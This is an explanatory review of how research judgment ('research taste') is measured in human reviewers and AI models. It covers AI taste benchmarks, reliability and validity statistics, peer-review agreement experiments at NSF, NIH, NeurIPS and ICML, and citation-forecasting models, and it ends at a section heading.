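# Measuring judgment about which research to pursue, in people and in AI models

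## What research judgment is and what a measure of it needs

Research judgment is the ability to choose well among problems, ideas and experiments before anyone knows how they will turn out. Many researchers call it research taste. Doctoral students use it to choose a thesis topic, and grant panels use it when they can fund only one proposal in ten. It differs from skill at carrying out research, because a programmer can write fast, clean code for an experiment that wasn't worth running.

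Research judgment covers at least two abilities. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), an early attempt to test the research taste of language models, separates strategic from tactical taste. Strategic taste is the ability to choose which problem or direction to work on and to notice when an odd result deserves a closer look. Tactical taste is the ability to choose experiments within a given problem and draw the right conclusions from them. If a team wants to know why a chatbot states false things with confidence, deciding that the question deserves a year of work takes strategic taste. Choosing to compare two training runs that differ in a single setting takes tactical taste, as does realising that their results differ no more than those of two runs with identical settings.

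*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI models choose experiments, divides research taste into picking problems, which is strategic, and designing experiments and interpreting their results, which are both tactical. It gives every participant a fixed problem, so it measures only tactical judgment, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of what to read in research taste.

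*TastyBench* lists as an open question whether strategic and tactical judgment go together. Until someone answers it, a high score for choosing experiments is weak evidence about choosing problems, so it is worth checking which of the two each test covers. Test designers don't always make this clear. In Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, reviewers of AI benchmarks report that about half of the papers they read didn't clearly define what they meant to measure.

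### Why anyone wants to measure it

Funders have the oldest reason to measure research judgment. If their panels choose among proposals no better than a lottery would, the reviewers could use the weeks they spend on panels for research.

AI has added a newer reason to measure research judgment. AI systems now write and run the code for experiments, and as that work takes less human labour, a project's productivity depends more on the choice of what to run. Computing power is still scarce, and a model that picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn treat research taste as a multiplier on compute. Forecasters of AI progress need a number for that multiplier, and until recently they relied on experts' guesses.

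In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) want AI systems to take over part of AI safety research, which requires models to be good at tasks whose results are hard to check, such as telling a promising research proposal from a poor one. A model might choose well in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able or more efficient, and badly in alignment research, which aims to make them behave as intended. Capabilities work often comes with a score that goes up or down within hours, but much alignment work has no such score.

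### Terms

Scoring a judgment requires a later fact or verdict to compare it with, called the *criterion*. If a panel rates proposals in 2020 and someone counts the resulting citations in 2025, the citations are the criterion. Good criteria are hard to find. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on testing AI, notes that anyone who already had a perfect measure of reasoning ability would not need a reasoning benchmark. The problem is worse for research, because the value of a line of work can take decades to become clear.

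*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree. If two reviewers score the same hundred proposals and their scores correlate at 0.25 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.25. *Validity* is how strongly a judgment correlates with what it is meant to predict. If a panel's scores correlate at 0.3 with later citations, their validity as a forecast of citations is 0.3. Their validity as a forecast of anything more important may be different.

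A test can be reliable and still invalid. The Stanford chapter gives a hypothetical example of a coding benchmark that ranks models in almost the same order every time, with items taken from a popular tutorial site. The top models turn out to be those that trained on that site, so the ranking measures memory rather than coding ability.

*Range restriction* is the weakening of a correlation when we can observe only the items that were selected. Suppose a panel's scores correlate at 0.6 with later success across all applicants, and the funder supports the top tenth. If scores and success both follow a bell curve, the correlation among the funded projects alone is about 0.29, because their scores vary much less. An analyst who looked only at those projects would conclude that the panel was much worse than it is. Nearly all evidence on research judgment has this problem in some form. As Scannell,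 Bosley and colleagues observe in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, drug companies never give their rejected compounds to patients, so nobody finds out which rejections were mistakes. *TastyBench*, which drew on published papers whose experiments had worked, acknowledges that it probably can't show whether a model recognises a dead end.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two items and picks the better one, so guessing scores 50% on average. Judges don't have to agree on what a seven out of ten means, but the format needs many pairs. With the 92 pairs in Baig and colleagues' benchmark, a guesser's score would typically land about five percentage points above or below 50%.

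*Contamination* means that a model has seen the answer, or reports of it, in its training data. A model that prefers a famous 2017 idea to its forgotten rival may only be remembering which one became famous. Human judges can have the same advantage, but few have read as much as a model. One defence is to keep the tasks secret, as Jaffe and Sherburn do. Another is to ask before the outcome exists, which they call a prospective test. They note that most tests of models' research judgment have been retrospective, in which the model ranks finished papers or its ideas get credit for resembling papers that later did well.

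### What better judgment is worth

Suppose a funder has N candidate projects and can support one. The true value of the candidates has a standard deviation of s, and the funder's ratings have validity r. If ratings and values follow a bell curve, then a project that rates one standard deviation above average is worth, on average, r × s more than the average project. The rest of its apparent lead is noise. The top-rated of N projects will sit some way above the mean rating, and that distance, in standard deviations, is E(N), the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Picking the top-rated project instead of a random one therefore gains, on average:

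gain = r × s × E(N)

E(N) has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* includes a lookup table that gives 1.5388 for ten draws and 2.5076 for a hundred. With r = 0.3, choosing the top-rated of ten candidates gains 0.46 s, and choosing the top-rated of a hundred gains 0.75 s. With r = 0.6, ten candidates are enough to gain 0.92 s. If s is worth a month of a team's work, choosing from ten candidates gains about two weeks at r = 0.3 and nearly four at r = 0.6.

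So doubling the validity raises the gain more than collecting ten times as many proposals does, and it leaves fewer proposals to read. A funder would need more than 500 candidates to reach 0.92 s with the weaker judge, because E(N) grows very slowly. The gain rises in direct proportion to r, but E(N) always stays below √(2 ln N), so it is under 5.3 even with a million candidates.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) use a decision model to make this argument for drug discovery. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though research tools became far faster and cheaper. In the model, every candidate drug has one score for its result on an early test, say in mice, and another for how well it would do in patients. The two scores follow a joint normal distribution, and their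 correlation is the test's validity. The company takes forward every candidate above a threshold on the early test, and a candidate counts as a true positive if it would also clear a threshold in patients. Raising the early threshold means screening more candidates for each one that passes. If only the top 1% pass, the company has to screen about 100 to find one.

Scannell and Bosley then calculate what share of the chosen candidates are true positives, assuming either that one candidate in 100 would succeed or that one in 100,000 would. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved that share more than screening ten times as many candidates did. Where the correlation was very low, screening more candidates hardly helped.

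This result concerns the chance that a pick succeeds, whereas the formula above gives the average gain, and the rule about 0.1 doesn't hold at every scale. Drug companies screen thousands or millions of compounds. By the formula, going from 10,000 candidates to 100,000 raises the gain by only about 14%, while increasing validity from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it by 20%. For a funder, going from ten proposals to a hundred raises the gain by 63%, more than a 0.1 increase in validity from either 0.3 or 0.5 would. Small funders should probably care about both validity and the number of proposals.

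Scannell and Bosley count an expert's gut feeling and a management meeting's ranking as tests like any other, so two more of their results apply to panels and committees. The first is that one good test can beat several mediocre ones in a row. In their example, 14 candidates had to be screened for each true positive when using a single test with a correlation of 0.9. With three successive tests with correlations of 0.6, the number rose to 70, and a larger share of failures still got through. The second result is that adding a second test can make selection worse if it agrees closely with the first and only weakly with the outcome. A second reviewer who shares the first one's prejudices would have the same effect.

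All of this is a model, and the historical evidence for it is suggestive at best. Scannell and colleagues give the example of antibiotics, where researchers who tested a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 did better than companies that screened some ten million compounds against isolated molecular targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One objection is that the early researchers had easier discoveries to make. Scannell and Bosley reply that people who say this rarely define what made the discoveries easy, and may underrate how hard they were at the time.

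### How noise limits validity

A reviewer's score is part settled opinion and part noise from things like a bad mood or the order in which the proposals arrived. The noise is unrelated to how the project will go, so it can only weaken the link between the score and the outcome. Validity can therefore never exceed the square root of reliability. If reviewers' scores have a reliability of 0.25, their validity is at most 0.5, however accurate their settled opinions are, and a funder who relies on one such reviewer to choose among ten projects can expect to gain no more than 0.77 s.

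Averaging the scores of four such reviewers raises the reliability to 0.57 and the ceiling to 0.76, if their noise is independent. The mean score may still fall below that ceiling, because averaging doesn't remove errors the reviewers share. If all four hold the same mistaken theory of what makes good research, they will agree closely and their mean score will still reflect the mistake.

Noise in the criterion similarly weakens the measurement. If luck accounts for half of the variation in citations, even a perfect judge's ratings of papers' merit would correlate at only 0.71 with citation counts. A low score on a test of research judgment can therefore come from poor judgment or from a poor criterion, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

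Small samples add further uncertainty. Scannell and colleagues estimate that it takes hundreds of cases to distinguish a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 with any confidence, though in drug development that difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per candidate. By their estimate, the 38 papers that *TastyBench* ranked are too few to tell the two correlations apart.

### When one idea is worth more than the rest together

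The formula assumes a bell curve, in which the best of a hundred projects is not vastly better than the others. Citations have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few papers collect a large share of the total, and the value of research may well follow the same pattern. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, and the results were often similar but sometimes different.

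Heavy tails cause a problem for tests that report average accuracy. Imagine a hundred ideas, of which one is worth 1,000 and the others are worth about 1 each. Only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs include the great idea, so a judge who orders all the other ideas perfectly but puts the great one last still gets 98% of the pairs right. A funder should instead hire a judge who always spots the great idea and flips a coin for every other pair, but that judge scores only 51%, barely above chance.

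Real judges won't be so extreme, but in any list of N items, the best one appears in only 2/N of the pairs. Correlations have a related problem, because a single huge success can determine the result. The figure may change completely depending on whether the sample includes one. If the aim is to find the best idea, it helps to measure directly how often a judge's top picks include it, or how much of the total value they capture. This requires large samples because great ideas are rare.

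### The criteria in use

Existing studies check research judgment against these things:

- **Other judges:** whether independent reviewers of the same paper or proposal reach the same verdict.
- **Later citations:** how often other researchers cite a paper, or, in *TastyBench*, how fast its citations accumulate, which the models in that test predicted poorly.
- **Replications:** whether a published finding turns up again when another team repeats the study.
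- **Experimental results:** whether a forecaster can predict an outcome without having seen it.
- **Ideas carried out:** whether the ideas that judges rated highly on paper still look good after researchers have executed them.
- **The path a field took:** in *IdeaTaste*, how closely proposals that a model writes from the literature up to 2025 match what the same research communities published in 2026.
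- **Compute saved:** in *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier, meaning how many times less experimental compute a researcher needs than a baseline to reach the same score (the best model needed less than half as much as the human experts).
- **Expert preference:** in *TASTE*, which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would rather see done.

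## Peer review: whether reviewers agree and whether they pick influential work

Peer review is the most common use of research judgment. Journals and conferences ask researchers to judge finished papers, and funders ask them to judge proposals. Proposals are the purer test of judgment because there are no results yet. But reviewers of finished papers still have to guess whether anyone will build on the work, and papers leave better records than proposals do.

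### How far reviewers agree

Cole, Cole and Simon reported the best-known early experiment in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981). They took 150 proposals on which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided, 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and sent each to about four new reviewers. The new average ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.60 to 0.66. They then ranked the 50 proposals in each field by each set of ratings. A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, compared with the half expected by chance. Cole and colleagues concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and its applicant, and about half on luck in which reviewers are assigned.

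Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that counting these "reversals" adds nothing to the correlations and only makes them sound worse. The arithmetic supports this. If two sets of ratings follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.62, about 29% of the proposals will fall in the top half of one set and the bottom half of the other, slightly more than Cole and colleagues counted. Harnad also pointed out that NSF officers don't choose from a pool in which exactly half the proposals deserve funding, and that they read the reviewers' comments as well as the ratings.

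Single reviewers agreed much less than averaged ratings did. For the same proposals, Cicchetti (1991), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, reports single-reviewer reliabilities between 0.25 and 0.37, depending on the field and the group of reviewers. Averaging the ratings of four reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.32, should give a reliability of 0.65, close to what Cole and colleagues saw.

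Agreement among journal reviewers is no better. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34. Larger studies reported lower agreement, and the average fell to 0.23 in a model that gave them more weight, so Bornmann and colleagues consider the high figures less credible than the low ones. The average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on verdicts such as "accept" or "reject" beyond what chance would produce, was 0.17.

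Critics of kappa point out that it can be low even when reviewers nearly always give the same verdict. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, argues that alternative versions of kappa show much better agreement. Even in that study, reviewers agreed about acceptance but not about rejection.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found the least agreement among reviewers. They recruited 43 reviewers for mock panels modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and gave them 25 cancer research applications. Two ratings of the same application were, on average, no more alike than ratings of two different applications. But NIH had eventually funded all 25, some only after a resubmission. The sample contained no hopeless proposals,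 so there were few obvious differences in quality for reviewers to agree on. Half of the proposals in the 1981 experiment had been rejected, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reliability averaged 0.50 to 0.65, depending on the funder, which is moderate but below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. If single reviewers are as unreliable as older studies suggest, a funder would need between 6 and 15 of them per application to reach 0.75. Reviewers' stable tendencies to be harsh or generous accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement. Specialists whom the funders had picked for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

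So the usual remedies, such as better-matched experts or corrections for harsh reviewers, probably can't do much to reduce disagreement. Stephen Cole, a co-author of the 1981 experiment, argued in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* that reviewers disagree because researchers at the frontier of any science have not yet reached a consensus about what is good. Most of the evidence fits this explanation, but *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assess applications to an EU research programme.

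### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has directly measured how likely a second committee is to reach a different decision on a paper, which these correlations don't measure. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two independent committees review each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

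| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Acceptances, adding the two committees together | 87 | 401 |
| Share of acceptances where the other committee said no | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. Most submissions are rejected, so much of their agreement was about rejections. In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195. In 203 of those 401 acceptances, the other committee had not accepted the paper. Without the experiment, NeurIPS would have accepted about 2,240 papers that year. At that rate, a second set of committees would have rejected roughly 1,130 of them.

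If the committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted, instead of 51%. By this measure, their agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. The 2014 experiment was small, and Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept between 38% and 64%.

The committees agreed less when selection was stricter. In 2021 they chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or "spotlight" presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. This is partly to be expected, since two people who each pick a few items from a large pile will rarely pick the same ones. But the committees' advantage over random choice also shrank, from 35% to 8%, though the 8% is a rough figure because it is based on so few papers. Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. In *The Influence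 of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Reviewers can apparently agree on which work is weak, but they have much more trouble agreeing on which is excellent, and that is the work a funder with little money is trying to find.

Some of the split decisions in 2021 were close calls. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of each paper, marked some of their decisions as ones that could go either way. Counting those as agreement lowers the share of papers with split decisions from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

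Many researchers suspect that reviewing has deteriorated as machine learning has grown since 2014. Huang tested this in *The Review Lottery* (2026) using public scores from ICLR, another large conference, where submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. Huang's model separates the quality that a paper's reviewers agree on from their individual noise, then simulates two committees for every paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. The true figure may be higher, because when Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors didn't withdraw.

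### Whether scores predict influence

Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. They add that it may be better for reviewers' mistakes to vary, so that no one kind of paper is always rejected.

To see whether the 2014 committees had picked well, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citations seven years later. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, where the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but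 bad at identifying good ones.

Part of that contrast is due to range restriction: the accepted papers were the top quarter, and their scores varied less than those of the rejected papers. If scores followed a bell curve and had the same linear relation to citations across all submissions, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below that. So the reviewers were probably worse at distinguishing among the top papers, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the raw correlations.

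Reviewers in 2014 were also asked separately whether a paper might have a major impact. Their answers predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 among accepted papers. The best predictor on the form was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing both makes reviewers confident and attracts citations.

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The three journals accepted only about 60, but other journals published most of the rest, and 808 were eventually published. The three journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. This is weak evidence of poor judgment, because picking 60 of the 808 at random would also have missed all 14 about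 a third of the time. Across the whole sample, the editors and reviewers did better than chance, since the manuscripts they rated lower later received fewer citations.

For grants, the main dispute is over whether NIH review scores predict productivity. Li and Agha (2015; annotated by Science in the Classroom as *Does peer review choose the best science?*) studied about 130,000 funded NIH applications. They found that grants with better scores led to more publications and citations, even after controlling for the applicant's record. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 of these grants with percentile scores of 20 or better (lower is better) and found that scores barely distinguished the productive ones. *Research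 Funding*, an essay that argues for a modified lottery, says that scores in that range did scarcely better than chance. It also cites two earlier studies, one of more than 400 applications and one of 1,492, in which scores predicted productivity poorly.

Both analyses can be right. Fang and colleagues kept about four-fifths of the grants, but the fifth they dropped contained much of the variation in scores. For example, if 80 of 100 funded grants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 20 and the other 20 have scores spread evenly from 20 to 50, the standard deviation of the scores is 11.9 for all 100 grants and 5.8 for the best 80. If productivity also falls in a straight line as scores get worse, with the same scatter everywhere, a correlation of 0.20 across all 100 grants becomes 0.10 across the best 80. Scores then explain 1% of the variation in productivity instead of 4%. Under the same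 assumptions, the correlation would have been 0.44 if NIH had funded every applicant, from percentile 0 to 100.

That last figure is hypothetical, since nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. The range-restriction argument also doesn't much help an applicant near the cut-off. NIH success rates are often so low that the cut-off falls within the top 20 percentiles, where the scores are least informative. A panel can be useful for rejecting the bottom half of proposals and still be nearly useless for choosing between the 8th percentile and the 14th. This is the best argument for a partial lottery, in which a panel removes the weak proposals and winners are drawn at random from the rest.

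### Novel proposals and programme officers' discretion

Reviewers may also share a bias against unfamiliar ideas, as many scientists suspect. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a grant competition at a medical school. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, and measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in the literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

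The random assignment makes it unlikely that novel proposals got lower scores because they drew harsher reviewers. But the experiment had no independent measure of the proposals' worth. If highly novel projects fail more often, a lower average score may be fair. Whether funders should rely on that average depends on how much the rare successes are worth, which the average doesn't show. A proposal that gets two nines and two ones has the same mean as one that gets four fives, though a funder hoping for a breakthrough should probably prefer the first.

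ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy technology, lets its programme directors act on that preference. They see the reviewers' scores but don't have to follow them. Goldstein and Kearney, in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared the directors' choices with a selection based on scores alone. The directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic, so the agency funded more uncertain and more creative projects.

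This is good evidence that discretion changes which projects get money, but to tell whether programme directors have better judgment than panels, one would need to compare how the two sets of projects turned out over decades. ARPA-E's directors may also be unusual, because the agency recruits them to take risks.

### Authors as judges of their own papers

Authors know their papers better than reviewers do, but they have an incentive to exaggerate. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed NeurIPS 2021 authors before any decisions came out. The median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, although the survey included the recent acceptance rate of about 21%. Predictions up to 35% were fairly accurate, but higher ones had no relation to whether the paper was accepted.

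Rankings avoid some of this optimism, because an author can't put every paper first. Rastogi and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed on the order 32% of the time.

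The duplicated papers from the same year provide a benchmark. Suppose one committee accepts a paper and rejects another, and a second committee also accepts exactly one of the two. The experiment's rates imply that the second committee would choose the one the first rejected only about 15% of the time. Two papers by the same author are probably more alike than two random submissions, which would raise that figure. Still, authors seem worse than a second committee at predicting the first committee's decisions. They may have poorer judgment, or they may be judging something other than what committees look for.

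Citations offer a way to tell. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 submissions to ICML, another large machine learning conference. Reviewers gave the authors' favourites only slightly better scores, 4.80 on average against 4.50 for the papers that authors ranked last. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) then counted the citations that 1,527 of these papers received over 16 months. They compared each author's top-ranked and bottom-ranked papers, and did the same with the papers that reviewers had scored highest and lowest. These were the average citation counts:

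| | Authors' ranking: top / bottom | Final review score: top / bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 / 13.8 | 25.6 / 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 / 6.4 | 10.0 / 9.2 |

The papers that authors ranked first among their own submissions received about twice as many citations as those they ranked last. When papers were compared by review score instead, the gaps were smaller and not statistically significant. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors, and 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions. Su and colleagues conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do.

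For accepted papers, that conclusion depends heavily on one paper, the most cited in the data, with 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first, but its review score was lower than those of their other submissions, so it widened the citation gap for self-rankings and narrowed the gap for review scores. The comparison covers only 280 authors with several accepted papers. If just one of them wrote that paper, leaving that author out would cut the gap for self-rankings to about 10 citations and widen the gap for review scores to about 11, putting the reviewers slightly ahead. A single outlier hardly affects the 75th percentile, where the two methods tie exactly, each with 21 citations for the higher-ranked papers and 15 for the lower-ranked ones.

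The authors' advantage is much more convincing among rejected papers, where it doesn't depend on one outlier and the review scores predicted almost nothing. Su and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who has decided to reject a paper has little reason to think hard about whether it deserves a three or a four.

The rankings may also partly fulfil themselves, because authors may give more talks about their favourite paper, release better code for it and write the follow-up. Su and colleagues ruled out some explanations of this kind by showing that favourites didn't appear online meaningfully earlier and that the gap remained without self-citations. They also argue that promotion at the conference can't explain a gap that was already there in the first two months, since new papers take longer than that to write. But authors may have started promoting their favourite months before the conference,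 and they can continue long after it.

ICML has begun to make limited use of self-rankings anyway. The method, the Isotonic Mechanism, changes the review scores as little as possible to make them fit the author's ranking. Suppose an author's four papers have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author thinks the third is better than the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. Su and colleagues tested it by taking one review score per paper and checking how close it was to the average of the paper's other scores before and after the adjustment. According to their reply to critics, *Rejoinder* (2026), the adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 15%, from 2.55 to 2.17, for authors with two submissions.

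Some of that gain would come from any ranking, even a random one, because averaging two noisy scores reduces noise. If a single score has a reliability of 0.3 and each paper has three reviews, ranking two papers by coin flip would still reduce the error by about 10%. The authors' rankings should therefore be compared with random ones. Measured that way, the authors' knowledge adds less than the headline figure, at least for authors with only two papers.

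Rastogi and colleagues object that the mechanism treats an author's ranking as the truth, even though co-authors disagree about a third of the time. A more practical concern is that authors may rank dishonestly. In theory, honest ranking serves them best, but only if their goals match the theory's assumptions. An author who mostly wants as many acceptances as possible might rank a safe paper low to lift a borderline one, and a professor might favour the paper of a student who is about to graduate. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) adds that conferences happen every year, so authors can experiment until they find what works. The 2023 survey had no effect on decisions, and 59% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it did.

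Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, describe a cautious design in which authors can choose whether to rank their papers, and scores adjusted using the rankings don't decide acceptance. If the adjusted scores differ a lot from the originals, the area chair is told that the paper may need another look, but not whether the authors thought the score was too high or too low. Su and colleagues were also running a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 on how the length of an author's ranking matters, and in May they expected to report the results later in the year.

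### Models that predict the verdict

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o review 500 papers from ICLR 2022. Its balanced accuracy in predicting the conference's decisions, meaning the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 65%. They compared this with 66% for humans, a figure they derived from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. The ICLR decisions had been public for two years, so they may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

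Balanced accuracy is the right measure here because ordinary accuracy is nearly meaningless when most papers are rejected. In the 2021 experiment, the second committee agreed with the first on 77.0% of the papers, while a program that rejected every paper would have agreed with an average committee on 77.3%. The program's balanced accuracy would have been 50%, compared with about 67% for the second committee.

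Studies that predict scores can mislead in a similar way. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on past reviews to predict a paper's average review score. Its typical error was about 27% smaller than an individual human reviewer's. But individual reviewers are so noisy that a program could beat them without reading the paper. If a single review has a reliability of 0.3 and the target is the average of three other reviews, giving every paper the same middling score produces errors about 24% smaller than a human reviewer's. With a reliability of 0.4, the figure is 13%. Predicting the reviewers' shared opinion perfectly would reduce the error by 50%. The reported 27% is therefore somewhere between the result expected with no knowledge of the paper and the result expected with full knowledge of the reviewers' shared opinion, and it may be much closer to the first.

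Both studies used models that are now far behind the frontier. Newer ones may do much better, but that wouldn't settle whether they have good research judgment. At NeurIPS 2021 the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59. A model that had learned exactly what reviewers agree on, with none of their individual noise, would correlate at about 0.77 with either committee. It would predict a committee's scores better than any human committee could, and people would probably call it superhuman. But its scores would reflect nothing about a paper's worth beyond the reviewers' shared opinion. Among papers accepted in 2014, that opinion had almost no relation to later citations. If reviewers undervalue novel work, the model would undervalue it too, and more consistently.

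To show better judgment than reviewers, a model has to predict something that reviewers don't decide. The 203 papers that split the NeurIPS 2021 committees would make a good test. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, so it published nearly all of them, and differences in their later influence can't come from whether they appeared at NeurIPS. Each paper got one acceptance and one rejection, so the committees' combined decisions don't favour any of them, and a better judge could predict their influence more accurately. To rule out contamination, though, the organisers of a future conference would have to repeat the experiment and record the model's ratings before anyone cites the papers.

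## Forecasting citations

Citations are the most common criterion that doesn't depend on reviewers' judgments. They come from the separate choices of thousands of researchers, and databases already count them, so a test designer can score a million judgments without hiring an expert. But citations take years to build up.

### Extrapolating from early citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed a model of how a single paper's citations grow. It rests on three assumptions. Papers that already have many citations attract more, because they are more visible. Interest in a paper fades as later work absorbs its ideas. And papers differ in "fitness", meaning how strongly other researchers respond to them. Together these give a formula for the number of citations a paper has by time t after publication:

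c(t) = m(exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

- **m** is the average number of references in a new paper. Wang and colleagues set it to 30 for every paper.
- **λ** is the paper's fitness relative to other papers.
- **μ** is its immediacy. A lower μ means that citations come sooner, with exp(μ) as the typical delay.
- **σ** is its longevity. A higher σ means that interest fades more slowly.
- **Φ** is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes.

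For one physics paper, Wang and colleagues estimated λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2, with time in days. Five years is 1,826 days, and ln 1,826 is 7.51, so the expression inside Φ is (7.51 − 7.38)/1.2 = 0.108, and Φ is 0.543. Then exp(2.87 × 0.543) is 4.75, and 30 × (4.75 − 1) gives about 113 citations. The same calculation gives 11 citations after one year and 422 after thirty. As Φ approaches 1, the total levels off at 30 × (exp(2.87) − 1), or 499. This final total depends only on λ, and raising λ by 10% would increase the total by 35%.

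To make a forecast, Wang and colleagues estimate λ, μ and σ from a paper's first five years of citations. They tested this on physics papers from the 1960s, predicting a range for each paper's citation count 30 years after publication. The actual count fell within the range for 93.5% of the papers. This shows that the ranges were reliable, but not how narrow they were.

The formula can't be used to judge an unwritten paper, because none of its inputs describe a paper's content. Wang and colleagues deliberately avoid estimating intrinsic value and treat fitness, λ, as a measure of the community's response. λ can't be estimated until there is a response, so the formula can't distinguish a brilliant paper from a useless one on the day they appear.

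*Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (Weis and Jacobson, 2021) presents DELPHI, a system that tracks how a paper spreads through a network of papers, authors and institutions, using data from 42 journals. DELPHI predicts which papers will be in the top 5% for centrality in that network five years after publication. In a blinded test on past data, it identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. According to MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research*, it found more than twice as many high-impact papers as a method based on citation counts alone.

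DELPHI still needs data on how people reacted to a paper, though one year of it can be enough. Weis and Jacobson published a sample of the 2018 papers it picked using data up to 2019. By then, the median paper in the sample already had 140 citations. An investor might find such a list useful, but other researchers had clearly noticed these papers.

### Forecasts from concepts and text

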